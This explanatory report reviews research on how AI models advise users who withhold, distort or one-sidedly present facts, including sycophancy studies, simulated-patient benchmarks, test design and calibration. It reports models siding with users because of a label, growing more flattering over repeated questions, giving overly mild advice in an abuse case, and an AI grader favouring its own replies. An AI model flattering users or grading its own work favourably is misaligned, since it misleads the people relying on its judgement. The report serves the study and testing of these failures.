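The *ELEPHANT* test measures flattery accurately only if both versions of a post contain the same facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short course project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of flattery by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

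Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by always giving the model both parties' accounts in full. They wrote 60 disputes, about matters such as overhanging trees and inheritances, and varied only the order of the accounts and which one they labelled as the user's. Once they averaged over the order, any change in the verdict had to come from the label.

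Both models the researchers tested were biased, though both are now old. Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. For GPT-4.1, labelling a position as the user's multiplied the odds of the model siding with it by about 11,000 on average (calculated on a logarithmic scale). In a minority of disputes, though, the label made GPT-4.1 less likely to side with the user.

Christian and Mazor found that instructions were a poor remedy for sycophancy. When they told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. They had more success with a fresh copy of the model that saw the parties only under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". They then showed the copy's verdict to the original model, which still knew who the user was. The original model adopted that verdict 79% of the time, somewhat more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Some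 sycophancy therefore remained, but much less than with any of the instructions.

Hiding the user's identity can't supply missing facts. If the assistant has only the brother's message, the copy will read the same one-sided story. The method is more useful when a user pastes in an exchange of texts or emails, because that includes the other person's own words. The user may still have chosen which messages to paste.

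### Asking again about the same quarrel

The study of cold supervisors and unpaid debts found that models tend to commit to one reading of an ambiguous situation even in a first reply. People often go over a quarrel several times, and further questions can strengthen that commitment. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 604 invented episodes in which somebody's behaviour had several plausible explanations. Over four turns, the user kept asking for an interpretation without adding any facts about the event.

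The researchers scored each interpretation by whether it reflected well or badly on the narrator, giving more weight to those the model stated with more certainty. The average score rose from 3.8% on the first turn to 17.7% on the last, on a scale where zero is neutral. When the user had mentioned symptoms of social anxiety, it rose from 5.2% to 23.4%. The last question asked for a clearer answer, which could have made the replies sound more certain. But when the researchers asked it without the earlier turns, the replies were less certain and less favourable to the narrator.

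A follow-up question can have this effect even when it seems to invite doubt. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 messages about romantic relationships, each in eight wordings. Four wordings left open whether the user was right, and four presupposed it, for example by adding "I think these feelings are valid." After each reply, they asked, "Are you sure?"

The study used open wordings and wordings that presupposed the user was right. GPT-5 Mini's first replies accepted the user's framing at about the same rate for both (68% and 70%, as scored by the researchers). After the follow-up, the rate was 67% for the open wordings but 95% for the others. The share of replies that challenged the user fell from 22% to 17%. Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap between the wordings, and it challenged users about as often after the follow-up as before. The study never presented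 the partner's version, and it limited replies to 100 tokens (fewer than 100 words), which left little room for a second point of view.

If the brother asks a third time whether he was wrong and has added no new information, the assistant should be no more confident in its answer than it was the first time. It can tell him that his sister is the person who could settle the question.

### Advising without the other account

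The assistant could adapt the lawyers' question about the other side and ask him, "What would your sister say you did?" That might lead him to mention the lift. But he can only report what his sister has told him or what he can guess, and none of these studies tested whether asking this leads to better advice. In the *Science* experiments, approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which is at least a reason to bring it up.

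Asking the user is better than imagining the sister's view. Imagining another view can help. GPT-4o accepted the poster's framing in the condemned Reddit posts more often than people did, and this gap fell from 34 percentage points to 16 when Cheng and colleagues instructed it to generate two opposite perspectives. But the assistant can imagine the sister's complaints only from what the user's message includes, and it doesn't mention the lift.

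The assistant can also limit its judgement to the conduct the user describes. If someone writes that they have a "psycho girlfriend", the assistant has no basis for agreeing, but it can ask what she did. GPT-5 gave roughly this reply in one of the *ELEPHANT* examples, suggesting that the user look at specific behaviours instead of labels. The assistant can be more definite about facts that count against the user, because people have little reason to invent those. For example, if a user says they left rubbish in a tree, the assistant can tell them they shouldn't have without hearing a second account.

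For many quarrels, the user needs a next step more than a verdict. A good one works whoever was at fault. The brother could say he is sorry for being late and ask his sister what upset her so much. If she overreacted, this costs him little, and if he has forgotten about the lift, he will soon hear about it. The risk is that he takes the lack of a verdict as approval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted "neutral" replies that way, so the assistant should state that it isn't taking his side. It might write:

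"Screaming at someone in front of the family is a harsh response to them being 20 minutes late. But I've only heard your side, so I can't say who was right. Would she say you had let her down in some other way? Either way, you could tell her you're sorry you were late and ask what upset her so much."

The assistant needs to know more when the user plans something hard to undo. If a user wants to cut his sister out of his life, or report a colleague to their employer, the assistant should ask for specifics before it helps him act on his version of events.

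### When the narrator may be describing abuse

A serious objection to all this is that some narrators are describing abuse. Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend reads her messages, controls her money and has threatened her. If the assistant asks what he would say, she may take the question to mean that her account isn't good enough. She may already have heard his excuses many times and half believe them. As the surveys of patients showed, many people hide abuse even from clinicians, so if the assistant responds with doubt, she may not raise the subject again.

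The objection is right about the question, but the assistant only has to decide whether to give her advice on staying safe, not whether the boyfriend is guilty. That decision requires very little certainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that withholding the advice from someone in danger does 100 units of harm, and giving it to someone who isn't in danger does 2. The assistant should then give the advice if the probability that she is in danger is above 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%. A direct description of threats easily justifies a higher estimate than that, even if the assistant allows for exaggeration. It can tell her that threats are serious, explain how to contact a domestic abuse service from a device he doesn't check, and give emergency advice if she is in immediate danger. If her account turns out to be unfair to the boyfriend, this advice will have done him little harm.

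The next step also has to be safe if the worst reading is true. Asking the other person what upset them suits the brother's case but could put this woman at risk. Cheng and colleagues warn about advice that is too mild for such cases, like telling someone to breathe or talk to somebody instead of leaving a toxic relationship. In one of their examples, a boyfriend had stolen the user's medication. A person replied, "End it." GPT-4o recommended open communication and encouraging him to get professional help.

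A user can also leave out facts that count against the other person. Someone who writes that her partner "gets a bit intense" may be protecting him or have come to think of his behaviour as normal. The assistant should then ask, "Are you ever afraid of him?" or "Has he hurt or threatened you?" These questions can also bring out missing facts, but they show concern for her without making her defend her account.

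Believing every user wouldn't reliably protect victims either, because abusers ask for advice too. A man whose partner has fled may describe her as cruel and unstable, say she has taken his children for no reason, and ask for help finding her new address. The assistant can acknowledge that he misses his children and direct him to a family lawyer or the courts, which can hear her side as well. It shouldn't help him find her based on his account alone.

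## How well do AI models cope with users who withhold or invent facts, and how is this tested?

A user who hides or invents a fact usually has to keep doing so when the advisor asks questions, so a single message can't show how well a model copes. Researchers therefore test models in full conversations with a simulated user, a second language model told what to reveal, hide or distort.

### Withholding and inventing symptoms

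The most detailed test of this kind, *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), covers medical diagnosis. It used 85 practice cases from clinical exams, each with 8 to 16 facts that a patient could report. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient and five other models played the doctor. The doctor could ask questions for up to 20 turns and then had to name a diagnosis.

The simulated patient had 17 behaviours. In one, it cooperated fully. Ten others changed a single trait, mildly or severely: how much the patient disclosed, how consistent its story was, what it believed about its illness, how clearly it spoke, or how it treated the doctor. The last six combined two severe changes. Every doctor saw every case with every behaviour, for a total of 7,225 conversations. The table shows how often each doctor reached the right diagnosis with four of the behaviours.

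| Model playing the doctor | Average turns | Cooperative | Mildly reluctant | Withholding | Inventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 | 90.6% | 87.1% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 77.6% | 80.0% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.2 | 74.1% | 68.2% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.3 | 69.4% | 64.7% | 63.5% | 49.4% |

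Withholding facts lowered accuracy by 9.9 percentage points on average, and inventing facts lowered it by 22.4. Mild reluctance lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. The drop from inventing was statistically significant for all five models, but the drop from withholding was significant only for Gemini and DeepSeek. Incoherent patients caused no significant drop, because their rambling revealed at least as many facts as a clear account.

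Inventing facts did more damage than withholding them, even though the doctors heard slightly more true facts from patients who invented, so a shortage of information can't explain the difference. When a patient with haemophilia hid their bruising, swollen joints and family history, the doctors diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction, which was a sensible reading of what they had heard. An invented symptom does more harm because it points the doctor towards a different illness.

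Withholding and inventing facts together reduced accuracy more than their separate effects suggest. If the effects were independent, average accuracy with a patient who did both would be 49.4% (56.5% × 68.9% ÷ 78.8%), but it was 40.2%. One patient had a harmless form of vertigo triggered by changes in head position. All five AI doctors diagnosed it when he only withheld facts or only distorted them. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a mini-stroke. The fifth, Qwen, got it right by asking whether the dizziness had started when he rolled over in bed.

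### Does asking more questions help?

Luo and colleagues conclude that thorough questioning recovers withheld facts but can't make up for invented ones. As evidence on withheld facts, they report the share of the patient's facts that came out. When patients both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, this share fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for the two models that asked the most questions, and by 16 to 18 points for the two that asked the fewest.

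The accuracy figures support the conclusion less clearly. DeepSeek questioned patients for longest, yet its accuracy fell 11.7 points when they withheld facts. Claude questioned them for half as many turns, and its accuracy fell 9.4 points. When patients invented facts, accuracy fell slightly less than average for the two models that questioned longest. Five models are too few to settle the matter.

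The patient's instructions also made questioning more likely to succeed. In the published example, a withholding patient reveals a hidden fact once the doctor asks directly, explains why it matters and offers reassurance, so good questions had to work eventually. A real person determined to hide their drinking may never admit it.

One of the study's cases suggests that the second half of the conclusion is too strong. A patient was having a dangerous reaction to haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, but invented a headache and a stiff neck. Four doctors diagnosed meningitis. Claude asked a routine question about which medicines the patient took and found the real cause. Routine questions can bring out a true fact that the invented story doesn't explain, while more questions about the headache would only have brought out more of the story.

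The study has several limits. One model played every patient, and each patient's behaviour stayed fixed throughout, so a frightened patient couldn't become more open as the doctor earned their trust. The consultations included no examinations or laboratory tests. Four of the five models playing doctors ran without extended reasoning. The fifth, Gemini, used it and had the best results with cooperative patients but the largest drop with patients who invented facts. Newer models have since replaced all five.

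The study's biggest limitation as a guide to advice is that the doctor had to finish with one diagnosis. A doctor who said "probably a strain, but if you've been on a long flight, get your leg checked today" would get no credit if the patient had a blood clot. The study also didn't record how confident the doctors were, so a hesitant mistake counted the same as a confident one.

### Patients who exaggerate and narrators who defend themselves

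People also distort facts by exaggerating them or playing them down. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect and correct for this. Its simplest test uses a coin with an unknown bias, where Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. If every bias is equally likely at the start and 6 of the first 8 flips are heads, the chance of heads on the next flip is (6 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 70%. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, and larger ones often overshot towards 0% or 100%.

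In the medical part, models judged the urgency of 100 cases on four levels, from routine to emergency. A simulated patient revealed the symptoms over several turns in one of four styles: reporting accurately, exaggerating, minimising, or clinging to a self-diagnosis. The style did not depend on how ill the patient was, so an advisor that recognised it could correct for it.

The largest models did recognise the style. By the middle of the conversation, the best gave the true style a probability of about 80%, compared with 25% for a guess. But their judgements of urgency hardly improved as the conversation went on. When Samanta and colleagues added the model's own guess about the style to the question, several of the medium and large models judged urgency more accurately. These models had evidently inferred useful information about the style without applying it. Similarly, in the experiments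 on misleading suggestions, models could rate a bad suggestion correctly if asked but often followed it anyway.

Models also misjudged patients who reported accurately. They got 54% to 95% of the second-most-urgent cases wrong, often by calling them emergencies.

The other part used 100 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In one version, the model read the facts in order. In the other, it chatted with a simulated poster, who was neutral, blamed themselves or defended themselves. Chatting made models less likely to find the poster at fault, especially early on, when they had heard mostly background. Larger models corrected much of this bias as the damaging facts came out, and smaller ones mostly didn't.

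The poster's style did not significantly affect the final verdict, but it did affect what the models wrote before it. They reassured posters who blamed themselves, and sided against the other person when posters were defensive. In cases where the poster was at fault, a separate model judged 72% of the supportive remarks to defensive posters and 56% of those to self-critical posters unjustified by the facts so far. A test that scores only the verdict would miss this, although a user reads the whole conversation.

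All seven models tested in *BayesBench* belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024. They are small and old by current standards, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for judging how today's assistants behave.

Users can also mislead while saying only true things, by choosing what to emphasise. *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) tested this with mystery stories, in which models had to pick out the key sentences and name the people involved in the crime. In one story, 31 of 37 usable runs named the same wrong set of characters. Models chose a sentence that cast suspicion on someone 25 times, but never chose the adjacent sentence that cleared that person. The pilot had only two stories, and mystery writers try harder to mislead than most users do.

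### Building a test for advice

None of these tests quite measures what an advisor needs to do, which is to give advice that is safe if the user is hiding something and still useful if they aren't. A test that did could follow these steps:

1. Collect complete cases for which experts agree on the best advice.
2. Find the facts that matter by removing each one and asking the experts again. Keep some similar facts that don't change the advice, to see whether the model wastes questions on them.
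3. Make two incomplete versions of each case. In one, remove an important fact at random. In the other, remove it the way people with a motive would, more often when it is unwelcome.
4. Include candid users who send exactly the same messages as the users with something to hide.
5. Write rules for how each user answers questions.
6. Score the advice, the model's stated confidence, the questions it asked, the conditions it stated, and how it treated the candid users.

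The second step needs care because some gaps are much easier to notice than others. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) distinguishes a message that breaks off mid-word, a missing image, and a fluent question that lacks one necessary fact. The fluent question is the most realistic case and the hardest to notice, so a test that only cut messages short would overstate how well models notice missing facts.

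Simulated users need to be able to answer "I don't know" as well as yes or no. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the simulated patient can reply "The patient denies this symptom" when the record contains nothing about it. If a case didn't mention alcohol, this patient could deny drinking, and the test would mark the model down for doubting a denial that had no basis in the case.

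The third step tests whether the model considers how a fact came to be missing. In the earlier example, 1,000 users send a full medical history with the painkiller question. Among the 360 who choose to leave out alcohol, 25% drink heavily, compared with 10% of all 1,000. In the random version, a software fault deletes the line about alcohol from 360 of the 1,000 histories, whatever it contained. A user with that line missing then has only a 10% chance of drinking heavily.

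The messages look the same in both versions, so testers have to tell the model why the information is missing. They can then ask it for the probability that the user drinks heavily and calculate a Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the user drinks heavily and 0 if not.

| Stated probability of heavy drinking | Random removal | Removal with a motive |
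|---|---|---|
| 10% in both versions | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| 25% in both versions | 0.113 | 0.188 |
| 10% if random, 25% if there was a motive | 0.090 | 0.188 |

Only a model that distinguishes the two kinds of silence does as well as possible on both. The differences are about 0.02, so the test would need many cases to detect them reliably.

### Scoring one case

Of the 360 users who had a choice and left out alcohol, 90 are heavy drinkers and 270 are candid users, and their messages look identical. The table shows scores for six ways of responding to them. The losses are the same invented ones as before, 100 for a heavy drinker who takes the full dose and 5 for needless caution. Each question adds 0.6 to the user's loss, and disputing a user's answer adds 2. The scores also rest on the assumptions that 10% of heavy drinkers deny their drinking when asked, and that half of those who deny it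 will follow a limit if the advice states one.

| What the assistant does | Loss from advice | Loss from questions and offence | Total per user | Candid users disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the full dose at once | 25.00 | 0 | 25.00 | 0 |
| Advises caution and asks nothing | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Asks four questions, one about alcohol, and accepts a "no" | 2.50 | 2.40 | 4.90 | 0 |
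| Asks only about alcohol and accepts a "no" | 2.50 | 0.60 | 3.10 | 0 |
| Does the same and states the limit of three drinks | 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.85 | 0 |
| Asks only about alcohol, disputes a "no" and advises caution | 3.75 | 2.15 | 5.90 | 270 |

If the test scored only the advice, asking four questions would score as well as asking one. Counting the questions too reverses the order in which asking four questions and plain caution rank. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) reports a real comparison, using software that calculates clinical risk scores. With 30% of the values missing, treating the missing ones as normal gave the right result 89.9% of the time. Asking for every missing value raised this to 99.7% and took 1.9 questions per case. Calculating the highest and lowest possible scores first, and using them to decide what to ask, was just as accurate and took 1.1 questions.

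The total is also misleading, because an assistant that always advises caution scores fairly well without learning anything about the users. A good test would therefore report each column separately and include users whose history states that they hardly drink, for whom caution is wrong.

Graders need a rule for scoring conditional advice before they start. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* suggests that human and AI graders may have disagreed because there are two defensible views, one that an assistant should clarify before it advises and the other that it can give conditional safety advice straight away. The study also found that GPT-5.5 favoured its own replies when acting as the judge, but couldn't establish whether the cause was the model's identity or its style. Using AI graders from several companies, along with human graders, would reduce the effect of this bias.

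The ranking depends heavily on how often the simulated users lie. If 40% of heavy drinkers deny their drinking instead of 10%, the total for the assistant that accepts a "no" without stating the limit rises from 3.10 to 10.60 (lower is better). The assistant that disputes every "no" then scores better, at 6.05. A developer could therefore train an assistant to distrust people by testing it with simulated users who lie more than real ones do.

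### Do simulated users behave like people?

Some simulated users don't follow their instructions. Before choosing Claude Opus 4.5 to play their patients, Luo and colleagues tried several models on the same difficult role, which included hiding some facts and contradicting others. Claude carried out all nine required behaviours, and GPT-5.1 only two. With GPT-5.1 as the patient, the doctors would have seemed much better at handling difficult people than they were. Simulated users also make mistakes when playing honest characters. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a simulated patient mentioned occasional wine although its profile listed no alcohol use, an error that would invalidate a test case about alcohol.

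A simulated user can follow its instructions and still be unrealistic, because the instructions may describe someone unlike any real person. Researchers usually check for this by asking clinicians whether the transcripts seem plausible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework*, did so with 377 invented psychiatric interviews in which some patients conceal or exaggerate their symptoms. People with a background in psychiatry or psychology gave these interviews an average of 4.13 out of 5. They gave 4.19 to interviews that GPT-5.2 wrote without a method for modelling dishonesty, so the ratings couldn't show whether the dishonesty was realistic.

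*The Average Patient* (2026) applies a stricter check. It compares simulated patients with real people who have the same total score on a questionnaire, such as one that rates nine symptoms of depression from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Real people usually have some symptoms and not others, and among those with fairly high totals, 10% to 15% of answers were "not at all". For patients simulated by 17 language models, the figure ranged from 0% to 4.5%, because the models gave them moderate levels of nearly every symptom. The simulated patients were therefore too alike, even though each transcript may look reasonable on its own.

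The study also compared models with people who were lying. In an earlier experiment, researchers told 39 uninjured students that an injury would earn them a tuition discount, then had them fill in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. Their pattern of answers was close to that of injured students, and they answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often. When told to fake an injury, 15 of the 17 models raised both their total score and their share of "extremely" answers, whereas the lying students didn't raise their totals.

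Simulated liars may therefore be easier to catch than real ones, and a model that does well against them may do worse with people. However, this evidence is only about faking symptoms. The study had no comparison group of people who were hiding something, and hiding matters more than faking for an advisor trying to find out about a user's drinking.

Unrealistic simulated patients can also make a test useless. *The Average Patient* tested a system that interviews patients and rates their symptoms. When each simulated patient had a real person's set of symptoms, the system correctly judged 96% to 98% of the main ones, compared with 81% for a system that reported every symptom as present. But simulated patients given only a severity, such as "moderate depression", had nearly all the symptoms, so both systems would have seemed equally good.

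Giving the simulated patient a real person's answers restored between half and two-thirds of the natural variation. A test of omission could similarly start from real users' opening messages and facts instead of an instruction such as "hide your drinking". In Ask2Decide, simulated operators were far less likely than people to challenge a wrong plan without supplying the missing fact, which suggests that simulated users' answers to questions also need checking against real ones.

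Simulating patients whose openness changes during the conversation might also help. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient whose trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The model that writes the patient's replies receives a hidden fact only when trust is high enough and the clinician has met a condition specific to that fact, so it can't reveal it early. Compared with a fixed level of secrecy, this better fits the survey evidence that people hold back for fear of judgement. But the work is still in progress, and nobody has shown that real patients' trust follows these rules.

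### Training on evasive patients

A model can also learn to ask better questions by practising on simulated patients. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that score well. In about 15% of the training mix, the patient would reveal an important fact only in answer to a specific question. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill". She reveals that it is lisinopril, the cause of the swelling, only if the doctor asks for its exact name or type.

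Another 2% of the mix used adversarial cases, including patients who played down an emergency. In the mildest cases, the patient dropped the deception after one direct question. In the most difficult, the patient kept it up over several turns, and the model had to question them persistently but sympathetically. On a reward scale from −3 to 3, the model lost 3 points in these cases for missing a warning sign and 2 for failing to ask a critical question. It also lost points for conversations longer than 30 turns, to discourage it from asking about everything.

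| Result on 200 new adversarial cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good list of possible diagnoses, including the right one | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended something unsafe for that patient | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Treated the case as less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The model still missed a critical question in more than two out of five cases, and the drop in unsafe recommendations could be due to chance. These cases also came from the same process as the training cases, and the same automatic grading scored both. In a separate comparison of 97 cases, clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one 87.6% of the time. This is better evidence of general improvement, but it doesn't isolate how the model handled evasive patients.

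Training like this teaches a model what works on simulated people. In *ResidencyRL*, they never reveal hidden facts in response to a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?", so the model gains nothing by asking one. Real people sometimes answer an open question with something the advisor would never have thought to ask about. In the psychiatric intake study, one clinician learned more by remarking that the patient couldn't fight their way out of the numbness than by asking the previous question. The clinicians asked no question in 9% of their messages, while the model asked one in every message.

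A model trained on evasive patients may also learn to expect evasion. If the simulated patients usually give in on the third attempt, the model is rewarded for asking three times, and candid users will have to repeat themselves. *ResidencyRL* rewarded the model for building a good relationship with the patient, and its score for this improved, but the reward included no specific penalty for doubting a truthful answer. The developer could penalise such doubt directly by adding candid patients to the training whose opening messages are identical to those of the evasive ones.

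The interviews by Zhang and colleagues show how suspicion can lead to misdiagnosis. Their interviewer keeps a running score of how unreliable the patient seems and probes further when the score gets too high. The system correctly identified only 41% of the healthy patients and labelled many of the others as mildly ill. The researchers defend this as a cautious choice for a screening tool, but it means that most healthy patients received a diagnosis.

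It is also unclear how well the suspicion score works. It almost perfectly distinguished excerpts that human raters classified as reliable from those they classified as unreliable (0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its correlation with the same people's ratings was only 0.29. Both figures could be correct if one of the two categories was very small, but the 0.945 would then be based on only a handful of excerpts in that category. The paper also reports that the system identified 86.8% of patients' conditions correctly, but its results for each group work out at about 69%.

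### Confidence when the user has a motive

No published test seems to measure how confident a model is when a user deliberately withholds facts. *MedDialBench* includes patients who withhold facts but doesn't record the model's confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) recorded confidence for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. However, those questions don't involve anyone withholding facts, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to longer conversations.

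*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) comes closest to testing how models cope with withheld or invented facts. It tests models on the same medical case with different parts of the evidence missing, such as the scans or the blood tests. For each version, it compares how often the model answered correctly with the model's confidence before answering.

Testing a model on several versions of one case shows whether it is calibrated only on average. If it is right 90% of the time with the full evidence and 50% of the time without a key blood test, its confidence should fall by 40 points when the test is missing. If it always reported 70% confidence instead, it would still be calibrated across the two versions combined.

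Li and colleagues trained models to do this. On real emergency admissions, Kimi K2.6's Brier score improved from 0.131, when the model just stated its confidence, to 0.105 after training. The method could probably be extended to strategic omission, but the researchers removed evidence by category, so a scan's absence was unrelated to what it would have shown. When a user doesn't answer a question about alcohol, the omission itself may be evidence of the answer.

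To extend the method, researchers would need to know how often real users leave out a fact when it applies to them and when it doesn't. The 90% and 30% in the alcohol example are invented, so the right confidence may not be 25%. A developer could estimate the real rates by asking a random sample of users about alcohol after their conversations and comparing their answers with what they first wrote. Some people would lie again, so a sample that also agreed to a blood test would be better.
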